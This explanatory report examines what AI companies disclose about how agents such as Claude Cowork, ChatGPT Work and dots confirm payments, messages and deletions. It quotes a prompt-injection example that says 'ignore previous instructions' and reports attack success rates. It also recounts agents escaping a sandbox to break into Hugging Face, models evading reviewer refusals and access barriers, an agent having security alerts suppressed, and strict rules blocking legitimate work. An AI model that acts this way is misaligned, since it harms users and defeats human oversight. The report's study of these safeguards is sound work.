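# What AI companies disclose, and leave out, about how their agents handle sensitive actions

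## Which design decisions determine how an AI agent handles sensitive actions?

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps and changes things outside the conversation. For example, an agent can send a letter that a chatbot could only draft. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, both sold to the general public, can search a mailbox, fill in web forms and update accounts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model joined to ordinary software that calls and executes external tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test for its survey of 30 products, including only those that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, had write access to a computer and could handle loosely worded requests.

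An agent's sensitive actions are those that are costly, private or hard to undo, such as payments, sent messages, deletions and changes to access rights. Before anyone uses the product, its developer decides which of these the agent takes alone and which require confirmation, meaning that the agent pauses to ask the user for approval. These rules make up the product's confirmation policy. Some come from the model's training, others from hidden instructions, settings or code on the company's servers. Public information about them is patchy. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

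### How an agent works through a task

A language model only produces text. The harness, which is the software around the model, supplies tools, instructions and limits, and turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes the cycle at the centre of any agent. The harness combines the user's request with other instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a finished answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something, such as list the files in a folder. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a message for the user, which ends the cycle.

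The model therefore only requests a payment, and the harness can refuse that request or hold it until someone responds. Anthropic's documentation for developers using its agent software kit gives an order for these checks. The developer's own small programs run first and can allow or deny the request. Rules that forbid particular tools apply next, followed by the general permission mode. A forbidden tool stays forbidden even in the mode that skips approvals.

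Codex ranks the items in its prompt by role. The system prompt is text that the company or developer gives the model before the user's request, and the user usually does not see it. It carries more weight than the user's own words. But the results of tool calls are added to the same prompt, and they can include text that a stranger wrote in an email.

### Paying a plumber's invoice

When a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice that came by email, several people have already shaped the outcome. The harness sends the request to the model with a list of tools for searching mail, opening messages and making payments. The model returns a call to search the mail, then a call to open the message. This adds the invoice to the prompt, including the $400 amount and an account number. The model then returns a call to the payment tool. If the payment goes through, the model reports this to the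 user and the cycle ends.

Both the company and the user decide what an agent may read. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* divides tools into read tools, which open content such as an inbox, and write tools, which take actions. The user connects the mailbox and can leave out the folder of tax records. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, asks by default before opening a new website, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. A sign-in persists for later tasks until it expires, so a user who signs in to a bank to pay one bill may leave that account accessible to the agent during the next task.

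Developers also decide whether an agent treats text in an invoice as an instruction. Prompt injection is text placed in a web page, email or file to make the agent follow someone other than its user. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and transfer $1,000. The company adds that such an attack requires an agent that can both read outside material and do harm with its tools. An agent that pays emailed bills can do both. An invoice is harder to judge than Anthropic's example because invoices normally request money, so a forger only needs to change the account number.

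Whether a payment needs confirmation depends on the product, even within one company. OpenAI says that ChatGPT will ask before making a payment in the cloud browser. Anthropic bars its browser agent from purchases and financial transactions whatever the user's settings, and from completing instructions found in emails, according to its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In Claude Cowork, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, confirmation depends on the mode of the whole session and on a setting in the connector, the link to an outside service such as an accounting program. If a payment tool is set to "Needs approval", Manual mode asks the user, Auto mode runs the payment unless an automated check flags it, and Skip mode simply runs it. If the tool is set to "Always allow", even Auto mode runs the payment without the check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive.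 Anthropic's example of a destructive tool is one that deletes data, and a connector may or may not mark a payment tool that way.

Users don't always approve an agent's actions themselves. In Auto mode, an automatic reviewer (a second model or classifier) approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Business administrators also have some control. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, owners can remove Auto mode, and by default Cowork ignores a member's saved "always allow" choice for tools that write. ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, requires a face or fingerprint scan for each purchase, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). Neither the agent nor an automatic reviewer can supply a fingerprint, so this is a much firmer safeguard than telling the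 agent to ask. The scan requirement covers only the Wallet, however. A Dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on merchants' websites, according to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*.

The records available after an agent acts vary with the customer. Anthropic lets owners of Team and Enterprise plans export a stream of events, including tool calls and human approval decisions, but warns that the stream does not replace audit logging. Engadget reports that a Wallet approval creates a record that could help in a dispute. Neither record would necessarily show why an agent chose a particular account number. Bolin shows that in Codex, the user's computer receives a readable summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted version that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

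Agents also differ in how they handle sensitive actions when the user is away. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer but pauses when it reaches a confirmation, so a payment to a plumber would wait until the user responds. In Cowork, a scheduled task that needs an "Always ask" tool may wait for an answer, or it may finish without the tool and leave the bill unpaid. In Auto mode, a "Needs approval" payment can go through while nobody is watching. Anthropic advises users not to schedule purchases at all. OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. The software would then have to determine whether an earlier approval covers a new invoice.

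### Where the decisions sit

A company can place the same rule, such as "ask before paying", in any of several layers of the product. The choice of layer affects how firmly the rule holds, who can read it and how quickly it can be removed.

| Layer | Its part in the invoice example | Who can see it | How fast the company can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | The model tends to ask before paying, or to decline | Nobody can read it off directly; the company and outsiders infer it from tests | Slowly, through further training and a new model version |
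| System prompt | A line tells the model to confirm payments | The company, and the public where the company releases the text | At once on its servers; with the next release if the text ships in the program |
| Tool description | A label marks the payment tool as destructive or read-only | The tool's supplier and the developer who connects it | At once, and an outside supplier can change it too |
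| Automatic reviewer | A second model passes or blocks the payment | The company; users can read some of the rules in certain products | Quickly, by revising the rules or replacing the model |
| Product setting | The user puts the payment tool on "Always ask" | The user and any administrator | Within days, where the user relies on the default |
| Sandbox | Code runs apart from the user's computer | Anyone, if the code is open; otherwise readers of the company's description | With a software release or server update |
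| Server switch | This account has the new default, or does not yet have it | The company | At once, and for some users before others |

Trained behaviour is the hardest layer to determine precisely. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, a spokesperson said the company had trained it to ask before online purchases and to refuse high-risk tasks like banking, as quoted in Sherwood News' *OpenAI's new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos*. Such training makes these responses likely but doesn't guarantee them, and outsiders can only estimate how consistent they are by testing the agent on a sample of tasks. Developers report some results from their own tests in system cards, which are published reports on the safety testing and safeguards of a model or product.

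Instructions are easier to read, if the company makes them public. OpenAI does this for only some of Codex's instructions. The model-specific instructions and the passages that tell the model when to ask for permission to run a command ship with an open-source program, so anyone can compare versions. The content of the system message, which takes priority over them, comes from OpenAI's servers.

A tool's description can determine whether an agent asks the user before using it. Under the default rules for business plans, Cowork treats a connector's tool as read-only, and so exempts it from approval, only if the connector labels it that way. Most custom connectors have no labels, so all their tools need approval. Anthropic is similarly cautious on its developer platform, where built-in tools run without asking by default but tools from outside servers do not. Anthropic says this is because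 a supplier may add new tools later. Bolin notes that outside servers can change their list of tools in the middle of a conversation.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in detail the automatic reviewer for Anthropic's coding agent. The reviewer works from a fixed template with three parts that users can change: what to trust, what to block and what to exempt. A command prints the default contents of those parts, including more than twenty rules for blocking. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic withholds tool results so that hostile text in them cannot influence its decisions. If a payment agent had the same kind of reviewer, the reviewer would see a request to pay the plumber and a transfer of $400 to some account, but not the invoice. It could not tell whether the agent took the account number from the invoice or made it up. Anthropic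 acknowledges this limitation, using the example of a job number that the user never mentioned.

A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, does not cover every sensitive action. For example, it does not block a payment made through a connector. Codex's sandbox covers only the tool that runs commands, and outside tools must enforce their own limits. Anthropic likewise warns that isolation does not restrict what Claude does through access the user has granted.

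Settings are the most visible layer, but a user who has never touched them depends on a default that the company can change. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced on August 7 that new sessions on several plans would start in Auto mode from August 14. On October 22 it announced the same change for most Claude apps, beginning the following week. Anthropic argues from its own tests that the reviewer catches more dangerous commands than people do. Even if that is right, "Needs approval" now means something different for a user who kept the old label and received the new default. Because the company introduces such changes gradually, an agent can handle the same invoice differently for two customers on the same plan on the same day.

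### Three ways in which a decision can stay out of view

A company may not have published anything about a decision. Suppose the agent also drafts an email telling the plumber that the money is on its way. Michael and Roesner tested this kind of action in a walkthrough, a study in which researchers use a product step by step and record what it allows, asks and does. They set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the request with the tag "approvalRequired: false". The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. They inferred that an automatic reviewer had stepped in, although the product had not notified the user and offered no way to turn the behaviour off. Anthropic's current help page explains that "Needs approval"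 tools can run without asking the user in Auto mode, so a company can later disclose a decision it had left out.

Other decisions are public only in general terms. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT should ask the user before taking a step that would be hard to undo or would commit the user to something in the real world, for instance financially or legally. The company gives payments as an example, so ChatGPT should ask before paying the $400. It is unclear from this description whether ChatGPT would also ask before saving the plumber as a payee, or before replacing an old account number with the one in the new invoice. OpenAI says there that ChatGPT may restrict an action, but not whether the 2025 refusal of banking tasks still holds. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that the company has withdrawn the earlier product in favour of ChatGPT Work. OpenAI could answer these questions by publishing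 a fuller list of actions.

Outsiders cannot check some of the decisions that companies publish, and more documentation would not change that. Anthropic says that it scans all untrusted content entering Claude's context and flags potential injections. That content includes the invoice. If the payment goes through without a warning, the user cannot tell whether the scan found nothing, missed a forgery, or did not run. Michael and Roesner had the same problem with all five commercial agents they examined. Because the products were closed-source, the researchers could observe what each agent did with a permission but could not inspect the rules behind it.

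## How much do instructions and safeguards around the model change what an agent does?

Anyone who can run the same model under two sets of rules can measure how much the rules matter, even if they cannot read them. The experimenter changes the system prompt, the harness or the automatic reviewer and counts how often the agent does something it should not. Most such comparisons from 2026 show a large effect, and in one of them OpenAI reports that the rate of such actions fell by a factor of more than 100. But the effect is much smaller for OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra on ordinary computer work, and some added instructions hardly helped at all.

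### The hundredfold drop

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox during the company's own cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, and looked for solutions online. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, also took part. OpenAI had left some safeguards off so that the tests would show the models' full abilities. The agents therefore worked without the system prompts and automatic reviewer that customers get.

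OpenAI afterwards built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its assignment while it works on ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports the result in a single sentence, which says the propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt.

OpenAI appears to describe the same finding differently in its technical report on the incident. There it names the Codex harness instead of ChatGPT's, calls the experiments preliminary, and puts the lower rate at less than one percent of the baseline. The baseline was the rate with the kind of lightweight, generic system prompt that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI may have tested both products, or they may share the relevant parts, but it doesn't make this clear in either account.

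The statement is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A hundredfold drop from 50% leaves one bad run in 200, while the same drop from 1% leaves one in 10,000. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after the drop or the number of runs with the claim, and "can drop" may describe the best case rather than the average. The figure comes from OpenAI, not from the independent evaluator METR's investigation of the break-in.

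Even if the figure is right, the wording of the prompt may not explain the whole drop, because OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together. According to OpenAI, the Codex system prompts encourage the model to stay within bounds, so the wording probably accounts for part of the drop. But a harness can determine which tools an agent has and when its run ends. In the July tests, OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to join in the misconduct. If the production harness shortened the runs, some of the improvement came from giving the agents less time.

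OpenAI also ran Codex's automatic reviewer, Auto-review, over records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. This suggests that the reviewer can detect such actions, but it is weaker evidence that the reviewer would have prevented the break-in. A blocked agent would have tried something else, and these agents had already found ways around several obstacles.

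### Office work with and without a check

OpenAI's comparisons of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative because they give rates and cover work that ordinary customers might delegate. *GPT-6 Astra*, the page announcing the model, reports how often each model caused a misaligned outcome on computer tasks, with and without Auto-review. Auto-review checks certain commands before they run outside the sandbox. When it blocks one, it tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar.

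OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar comparison for the confirmation policy, which OpenAI gives the model as written instructions. OpenAI tested the models in realistic email, messaging, sales and project management applications. It made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but left a safe way to finish every task.

| Safeguard | Model | Misaligned outcomes without it | Misaligned outcomes with it |
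|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Auto-review | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Confirmation policy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| Confirmation policy | GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Auto-review removed about four fifths of Sol's misaligned outcomes but only a quarter of Astra's. This reduced Sol's rate from about nine times Astra's to less than two and a half times. A customer who compared the models on their rates without auto-review would greatly overestimate how much they differ with it on.

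Safeguards can change which model looks better. GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model, did slightly worse than Sol without the confirmation policy, at 19.7%, and slightly better with it, at 7.2%. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they show why ranking models without their safeguards is a poor guide to how products rank.

The confirmation policy had its largest effect on payments. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Its rate of data exfiltration, meaning disclosure of data to places it should not go, fell only from 14.1% to 8.8%, and Astra's did not fall (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). One plausible reason is that an agent can usually identify a purchase, so a rule about purchases is easy to apply, whereas an agent that sends a file to the wrong recipient may not detect that the action needs confirmation.

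OpenAI chose the tasks in these tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't estimate how often agents go wrong in everyday use. It also used a simpler research configuration to compare its models with other companies', and it notes that Codex users never encounter the version without confirmations. The two tests have different baselines for the same model, so the figures can't be used to tell whether Auto-review works better than the confirmation policy. An agent that pauses before a payment has not made an unauthorised one, but part of the policy's benefit still depends on the user, who may carelessly approve a bad payment.

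Auto-review depends on the agent accepting a refusal. In a separate test, OpenAI found that Sol tried to get around the reviewer's refusals in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did.

### Security instructions under attack

Deliberate attacks are a harder test of instructions than ambiguous office tasks, because attackers look for gaps in the instructions. Roshan and Nagesh (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, attacked two versions of a coding assistant made up of several cooperating agents. One version had no explicit security guidelines, while in the other every agent received about 500 tokens of guidelines, less than a page of text.

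The guidelines cut the success rate of single-message attacks from 19.48% to 2.60%, across more than 150 scenarios. When the attacker could continue over several exchanges, the rate fell only from 75.00% to 46.88%. These last two percentages are rough estimates because there were only 32 longer scenarios, of which 24 attacks succeeded without the guidelines and 15 with them.

The baseline probably makes the improvement look larger than a company would see, since most commercial products already contain some security instructions. Roshan and Nagesh also found that attackers needed more effort and more messages to defeat the protected version. An attacker more patient than the researchers might succeed more often. Roshan and Nagesh conclude that fixed instructions leave some risk, and they recommend checking the agent's state and intentions while it runs.

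Stricter instructions can also stop an agent from doing legitimate work. *CARI* (2026) studies malicious text that reaches coding agents through the output of programs they run. With a general warning that such output might be unsafe, attacks still succeeded 94.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% against GPT-5.4-mini. A detailed policy written with the attacks in mind cut these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but Claude's compliance with legitimate requests fell from 100% to 60.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 88.7% to 20.7%.

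Much of that loss came from rules about credentials, network access, files and permission changes. Harmful requests for these sensitive actions can look just like legitimate ones. A narrower rule against one attack with a recognisable pattern stopped that attack completely and blocked no legitimate work.

Other research found much less interference with legitimate tasks. In *SkillShield* (2026), security instructions that stayed in the prompt throughout the task reduced harmful actions across six models, and the refusal rate on 731 harmless task descriptions was only 0.14%. The choice of harmless tasks may explain the difference. The legitimate requests in *CARI* needed the same capabilities as the attacks, whereas many everyday coding tasks involve nothing that a security rule would restrict. An agent that pays bills and changes access rights would be closer to the *CARI* case, so its developer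 should expect stricter instructions to interfere with some legitimate requests.

The same instruction can also work in one harness and fail in another. *NameTrap* (2026) tested six coding agents running the same Qwen model while attackers tried to steer them into writing insecure code. With no added instruction, the attacks succeeded 56.0% of the time in Aider and 22.5% in OpenHands. A security reminder lowered those rates to 35.0% and 17.5%. In Claude Code, also running Qwen, the rate rose from 25.0% to 29.0% with the same reminder. The increase may be chance, but the reminder did not help there. Developers who copy a prompt from another product still have to test it in their own.

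### What training changes

Safeguards helped Astra only a little because there was little left to prevent. OpenAI trained the model to take care with consequential actions and to follow the confirmation policy, so it already had some of the caution that Sol needed an external check to provide. On the computer-use benchmark, Astra without Auto-review (2.4%) did better than Sol with it (4.3%). If later models follow this pattern, instructions and reviewers will matter less for the kinds of mistakes that training covers.

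Instructions still made a large difference to Astra in at least one setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the institute didn't tell it whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 runs when the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly.

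That is a thirtyfold drop from a change in the task's stated scope. The comparison is much cleaner than one in which the harness also changes. However, Astra often considered whether the exercise was a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how far this influenced its actions. The two remaining attacks happened despite an explicit prohibition.

Agents can also apply an instruction too broadly. In October 2026, a coding agent at OpenAI had been told not to send Slack messages. It took the ban to include automated security alerts and directed another agent to suppress them, according to researcher Jacqui Muller's account in IT-Online of OpenAI's disclosure. A person reading the instruction would probably not have expected the agent to switch off a safeguard. Publishing a rule's wording therefore helps outsiders understand what the company intended, but they still need tests to learn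 how the agent applies it.

### Which version a published test describes

Someone who delegates work to Codex or ChatGPT Work uses the model together with a system prompt, a harness and often a reviewer, so a test of the model alone does not show how the product behaves. For Sol, those additions cut the rate of bad outcomes by more than half in one test and by about four fifths in another. Testing the model alone is still useful because it shows what the model can do when safeguards fail, and because developers who build their own agents on the model may not add the same protections.

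OpenAI's announcement of Astra shows how easily a reader could mix up the two. The company reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, while Astra never did. OpenAI states that Sol ran without production safeguards, but gives no rate for Sol with them. Readers cannot reliably estimate that rate by applying the hundredfold reduction to the 48%, which would give less than half a percent, because OpenAI has not said that the two figures concern the same model and tasks.

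A test of the full product, by contrast, may soon describe a version that nobody can use any more, because the layers around the model can change quickly. A useful report would therefore identify the model version, system prompt, harness and settings, and give results for the same tasks with and without each safeguard. OpenAI's confirmation-policy results come closest, since they cover four models and break down outcomes by type of action. The hundredfold claim is public only in general terms. To check it, an outsider would need the tasks, both prompts and the number of attacks under each.

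## What do system cards and product manuals say about sensitive actions?

Companies mostly use system cards to report how often an agent asked before acting in their own tests, and they explain in product manuals which settings a user can change. Neither usually contains the rules the agent follows. Between its system cards for Operator in January 2025 and dots in September 2026, OpenAI moved its confirmation rules out of the trained model and into text that it can rewrite without retraining. Its most detailed public list of actions that need confirmation is in a guide for outside developers, and ChatGPT itself doesn't always follow that list.

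### Operator's rules for risky steps

Operator was an early agent that used a web browser by reading screenshots and moving a cursor. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains how the company decided when the agent should stop. The company separated tasks, such as buying a pair of shoes, from the actions within them, such as searching, opening the checkout page and paying. It sorted both by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. Paying required a confirmation. Operator was meant to refuse some tasks, including buying and selling stocks.

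OpenAI also tested the model without these rules on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, and found 13 errors. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. In the other five, the agent sent an email to the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and twice removed email labels in bulk. A rule about purchases and messages would cover only the first two. The reminder could have been the most dangerous of the five, even though it was a small change inside the user's own account that an agent might make without asking.

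According to OpenAI, confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the agent asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. Because the two figures are so close, OpenAI may have counted a mistake as prevented once the agent asked. But confirmation only prevents a mistake if the user notices it, and people often approve an email without rereading the address.

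Operator was also designed to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, and did so in 94% of artificial examples. On certain sites, such as email services, a feature called watch mode paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This kept the user present even when the model failed to recognise a risky step.

### What confirmation recall measures

OpenAI's main measure of whether an agent asks for confirmation is called confirmation recall. It is the share of situations requiring confirmation in which the agent asked for it. If 200 test situations require confirmation and the agent asks in 182 of them, recall is 91%. The measure doesn't count needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. It also depends on which actions the company thinks require confirmation, because failing to ask before any other action doesn't lower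 the score.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports overall recall of 91.0% for the agent that succeeded Operator, compared with 90.8% and 92.1% for two versions of Operator. OpenAI cautions that 91.0% is an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were false negatives. Presumably the agent had asked in those cases and the test did not count it. OpenAI gives no corrected figure.

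The company reports three actions it considers critical separately:

- 100.0% for editing permissions, for example on documents in cloud storage
- 99.9% for sending high-stakes communications
- 100.0% for completing financial transactions

If the overall figure comes from similar tests, most of the misses must have involved less critical actions, which OpenAI does not break down. It gives no separate figure for deletion, although deleting emails was one of the Operator card's two examples of a confirmation. OpenAI also leaves out the number of trials, so readers can't tell how much confidence a score of 100.0% deserves.

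The agent was worse than Operator at refusing high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. OpenAI had trained it to decline them, and it did so in 89% of tests, compared with 92% and 98% for the two versions of Operator. It may still have asked for confirmation before some of the tasks it didn't refuse, but OpenAI tested refusals and confirmations separately, so the published figures don't show whether it did.

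Watch Mode remained at launch, so the user had to stay with the agent for the rest of the run once it was working in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in bank or email account. OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent and restricted its network access, and said it might revisit all three decisions. OpenAI has since moved away from constant supervision, and both ChatGPT's cloud browser and dots now work while the user is away.

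OpenAI openly withholds some information about prompt injection. It describes "some, but not all" of the product's safeguards, because attackers adapt, and omits details of the attacks that outside testers tried. Its published results cover the model without the product's other safeguards. In tests where instructions on a web page directed the agent to fetch private data and send it away, the model resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the better-scoring Operator version. The other safeguards would have stopped some of the remaining attacks, but readers cannot estimate how many.

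OpenAI gave ordinary users a much shorter account. Its help page for the agent mentioned confirmations for "high-impact actions" and a watch mode on "certain sites", but not that the agent sometimes failed to ask for confirmation, or which actions OpenAI had tested.

### A policy the company can rewrite

Before March 2026, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into its models, so it had to change the model to change the policy. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to follow written policies that it receives along with the task. OpenAI writes a platform policy for high-risk actions, and developers who build products on the model can add a second policy in the developer message, a block of instructions that ranks below OpenAI's instructions and above the user's. In ChatGPT, OpenAI puts the confirmation policy in the system message.

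Suppose a developer sells a bookkeeping agent and writes that invoices under $50 need no confirmation. If OpenAI's platform policy requires confirmation for every payment, the model should follow OpenAI and ask. If the policy covers only large payments, the developer's rule applies and the agent pays. The outcome depends on the wording of OpenAI's policy, which the developer's customers have probably never read.

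OpenAI gives good reasons for the change. It can correct a faulty rule quickly, and developers can adapt the rules to their products. It could also let users set stricter rules for themselves, although it did not offer this in March.

Under the new arrangement, the model scored the same as the earlier GPT-5.2 on tests of whether it asks for confirmation. In the same card, OpenAI reports recall of 1.00 for financial transactions, 1.00 for high-stakes communications and 0.94 for general confirmations. These figures come from a new version of the test, so the rise from 91.0% to 94% since the ChatGPT agent card doesn't show that agents improved. OpenAI no longer reports a separate score for editing permissions.

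The scores have also become harder to apply to a product. A recall figure used to describe a model, and it stayed roughly valid until the model changed. It now describes a model together with a particular text. If OpenAI later revises that text, or a developer adds a looser policy, the published score may no longer hold, even though the model's name is the same.

The results are much less reassuring for deletions than for payments. OpenAI tested whether its models avoid accidentally destroying a user's work while coding. GPT-5.4 scored 0.86, slightly below GPT-5.3-Codex's 0.88. In a harder test, the agent had to undo its own changes after a long session in which they had become mixed with the user's work. GPT-5.4 preserved the user's work 53% of the time, up from 8% for GPT-5.3-Codex. A confirmation policy can help here only if the agent detects that the file it is about to revert contains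 someone else's work.

### OpenAI's list for developers

The GPT-5.4 card's discussion of confirmations omits the policy text that ChatGPT uses. The closest public equivalent is OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate a browser or desktop. It sorts actions by how much control the user should have over them.

| What the agent should do | Actions |
|---|---|
| Hand over to the user | The final step of a password change; getting past a browser's safety warning or a paywall |
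| Ask immediately before acting, every time | Deleting data; changing permissions, sharing settings or access keys; sending or posting anything; confirming payments; subscribing or unsubscribing; installing software; solving CAPTCHAs; changing system security settings; medical-care actions |
| Go ahead if the user's request already allowed it | Signing in to a site the user named; uploading, moving or renaming files; passing an age check; accepting a browser's permission request; sending private data for a use the user specifically approved |

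This is far more specific than anything in the system cards. It also states that an agent should do as much safe work as it can and ask only when the next step is risky. But typing private data into a web form already counts as sending it, because a site can capture the text before anyone submits the form.

Under these rules, an agent paying a plumber's emailed invoice could open the email, and it could sign in to the bank's website if the user had asked it to use that site. It could not treat the invoice as permission to pay, since OpenAI tells developers that only the user's instructions count as permission. Financial details are private data, so the agent would need approval before typing them in, unless the user had specifically agreed beforehand. It would have to ask again before confirming the payment, though it could combine the two questions if both steps were imminent and clearly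 defined. A good confirmation request would also explain what could go wrong.

The guide includes policy text that developers can copy. OpenAI presents it as material to adapt and does not say that ChatGPT uses the same wording. ChatGPT's rules probably differ. The guide tells developers to confirm every message before sending, but according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, the plug-in for Apple's Messages app that OpenAI announced in August 2026 lets users choose to have messages sent automatically. A user who relied on the guide to predict ChatGPT's behavior could therefore be wrong about sending messages, one of the most common sensitive actions.

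The guide was also written for older models. It names GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while OpenAI's current agents run on the GPT-6 family.

### What the GPT-6 Astra card adds

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes the confirmation policy in one sentence with two examples, "sending certain communications" and making purchases. The sentence doesn't specify which communications, so a user can't tell from it whether the policy covers a reply to a landlord or a calendar invitation to a colleague.

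For office and browser tasks, the company now reports what went wrong instead of how often the agent asked. Unlike recall, this measure includes harm from actions that the agent failed to recognise as risky, and it doesn't reward needless questions. But a low rate of unauthorised purchases doesn't show whether the agent asked first or avoided buying anything.

The results by type of harm suggest that some rules are easier for a model to apply than others. With the policy in place, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero, and its rate of weakening security settings fell from 8.1% to 1.9%. Its rate of unauthorised messages to outsiders fell only from 12.9% to 8.4%. Astra's rate for such messages was lower, but the policy made little difference to it, reducing it from 1.7% to 1.4%.

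Agents sometimes take sensitive actions without confirmation when they run into a barrier and look for a way around it. OpenAI tested this with obstacles such as an "access denied" error. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get past the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations had low stakes, and OpenAI left out protections that might have stopped the attempts. Even so, Astra's rate here is far higher than its rate of unauthorised purchases. An agent that is denied access to a folder may therefore still try to get in.

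OpenAI also found problems with permissions when it replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra in place of the earlier model. Astra sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave an automated process broader permissions than its task required. OpenAI says that this was very rare overall, and that Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. But the tasks were all internal, and the company cautions that the results don't directly measure safety for customers.

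### Dots and the actions that need approval

OpenAI launched dots on September 29, 2026. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its announcement, describes them as agents that can work around the clock and connect to more than 4,000 apps. Each has its own cloud computer. Their appeal is that they deliver work before the user thinks to ask for it. This makes approval harder to define, because the earlier rules were written for cases where the user had made a request and the agent could compare each step with it.

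OpenAI added an appendix on dots to the GPT-6 Astra card the same day. OpenAI states there that it wrote a custom confirmation policy for dots and gave it higher priority among the agent's instructions than the policy in Codex has. It does not reproduce the policy or list the actions that need approval. A reader has to assemble such a list from several places, and it remains incomplete:

- Purchases need approval, both through ChatGPT Wallet and with cards saved on merchants' websites. In the Wallet, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total cost and the card before approving, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet*.
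- A dot should not engage with agents outside its own ecosystem unless the user explicitly asks it to. This is the one rule in the custom policy that the appendix describes.
- Research that a dot starts on its own initiative is read-only, as OpenAI told Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. It can look things up but should not change anything.

Users can add their own rules, which OpenAI did not yet offer for GPT-5.4 in March. Tom's Guide recommends telling a dot that a budget is a limit, not permission to spend, and that approval of one email does not cover the next. Both rules are sensible, and they are needed because a phrase like "with approval" doesn't specify what counts as approval or what it covers. If a user says that up to $100 is fine for a coffee maker, some readers would take that as approval to buy one and others would not.

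The tests in the appendix give some idea of what the policy covers. OpenAI tested the automatic reviewer for dots on data disclosure, destructive actions, financial commitments, misuse of access, unauthorised communication and cases where it was unclear whether the user had given permission. The reviewer did slightly worse on the unclear cases. These categories show what OpenAI worries about, but not how the policy distinguishes between actions within each one, such as deleting one old draft and emptying a mailbox.

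Testers inside and outside OpenAI found that early versions of dots did not always handle sensitive disclosures well or ask for confirmation when they should have. After these tests, OpenAI rewrote the policy and repeated some of the scenarios, including cases in which the user had told the dot never to ask for permission. It reports that the changes worked in those scenarios. Because the policy is written text, OpenAI could change it without retraining the model. The appendix doesn't show the wording from before or after the rewrite.

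OpenAI tested dots against deliberate attacks by sending it 50,000 simulated emails, about a third of them malicious, and recorded no successful attack. It had given the attacking system the confirmation policy, so the result did not depend on keeping the policy secret. OpenAI acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain, but says that exploiting them usually takes extensive preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

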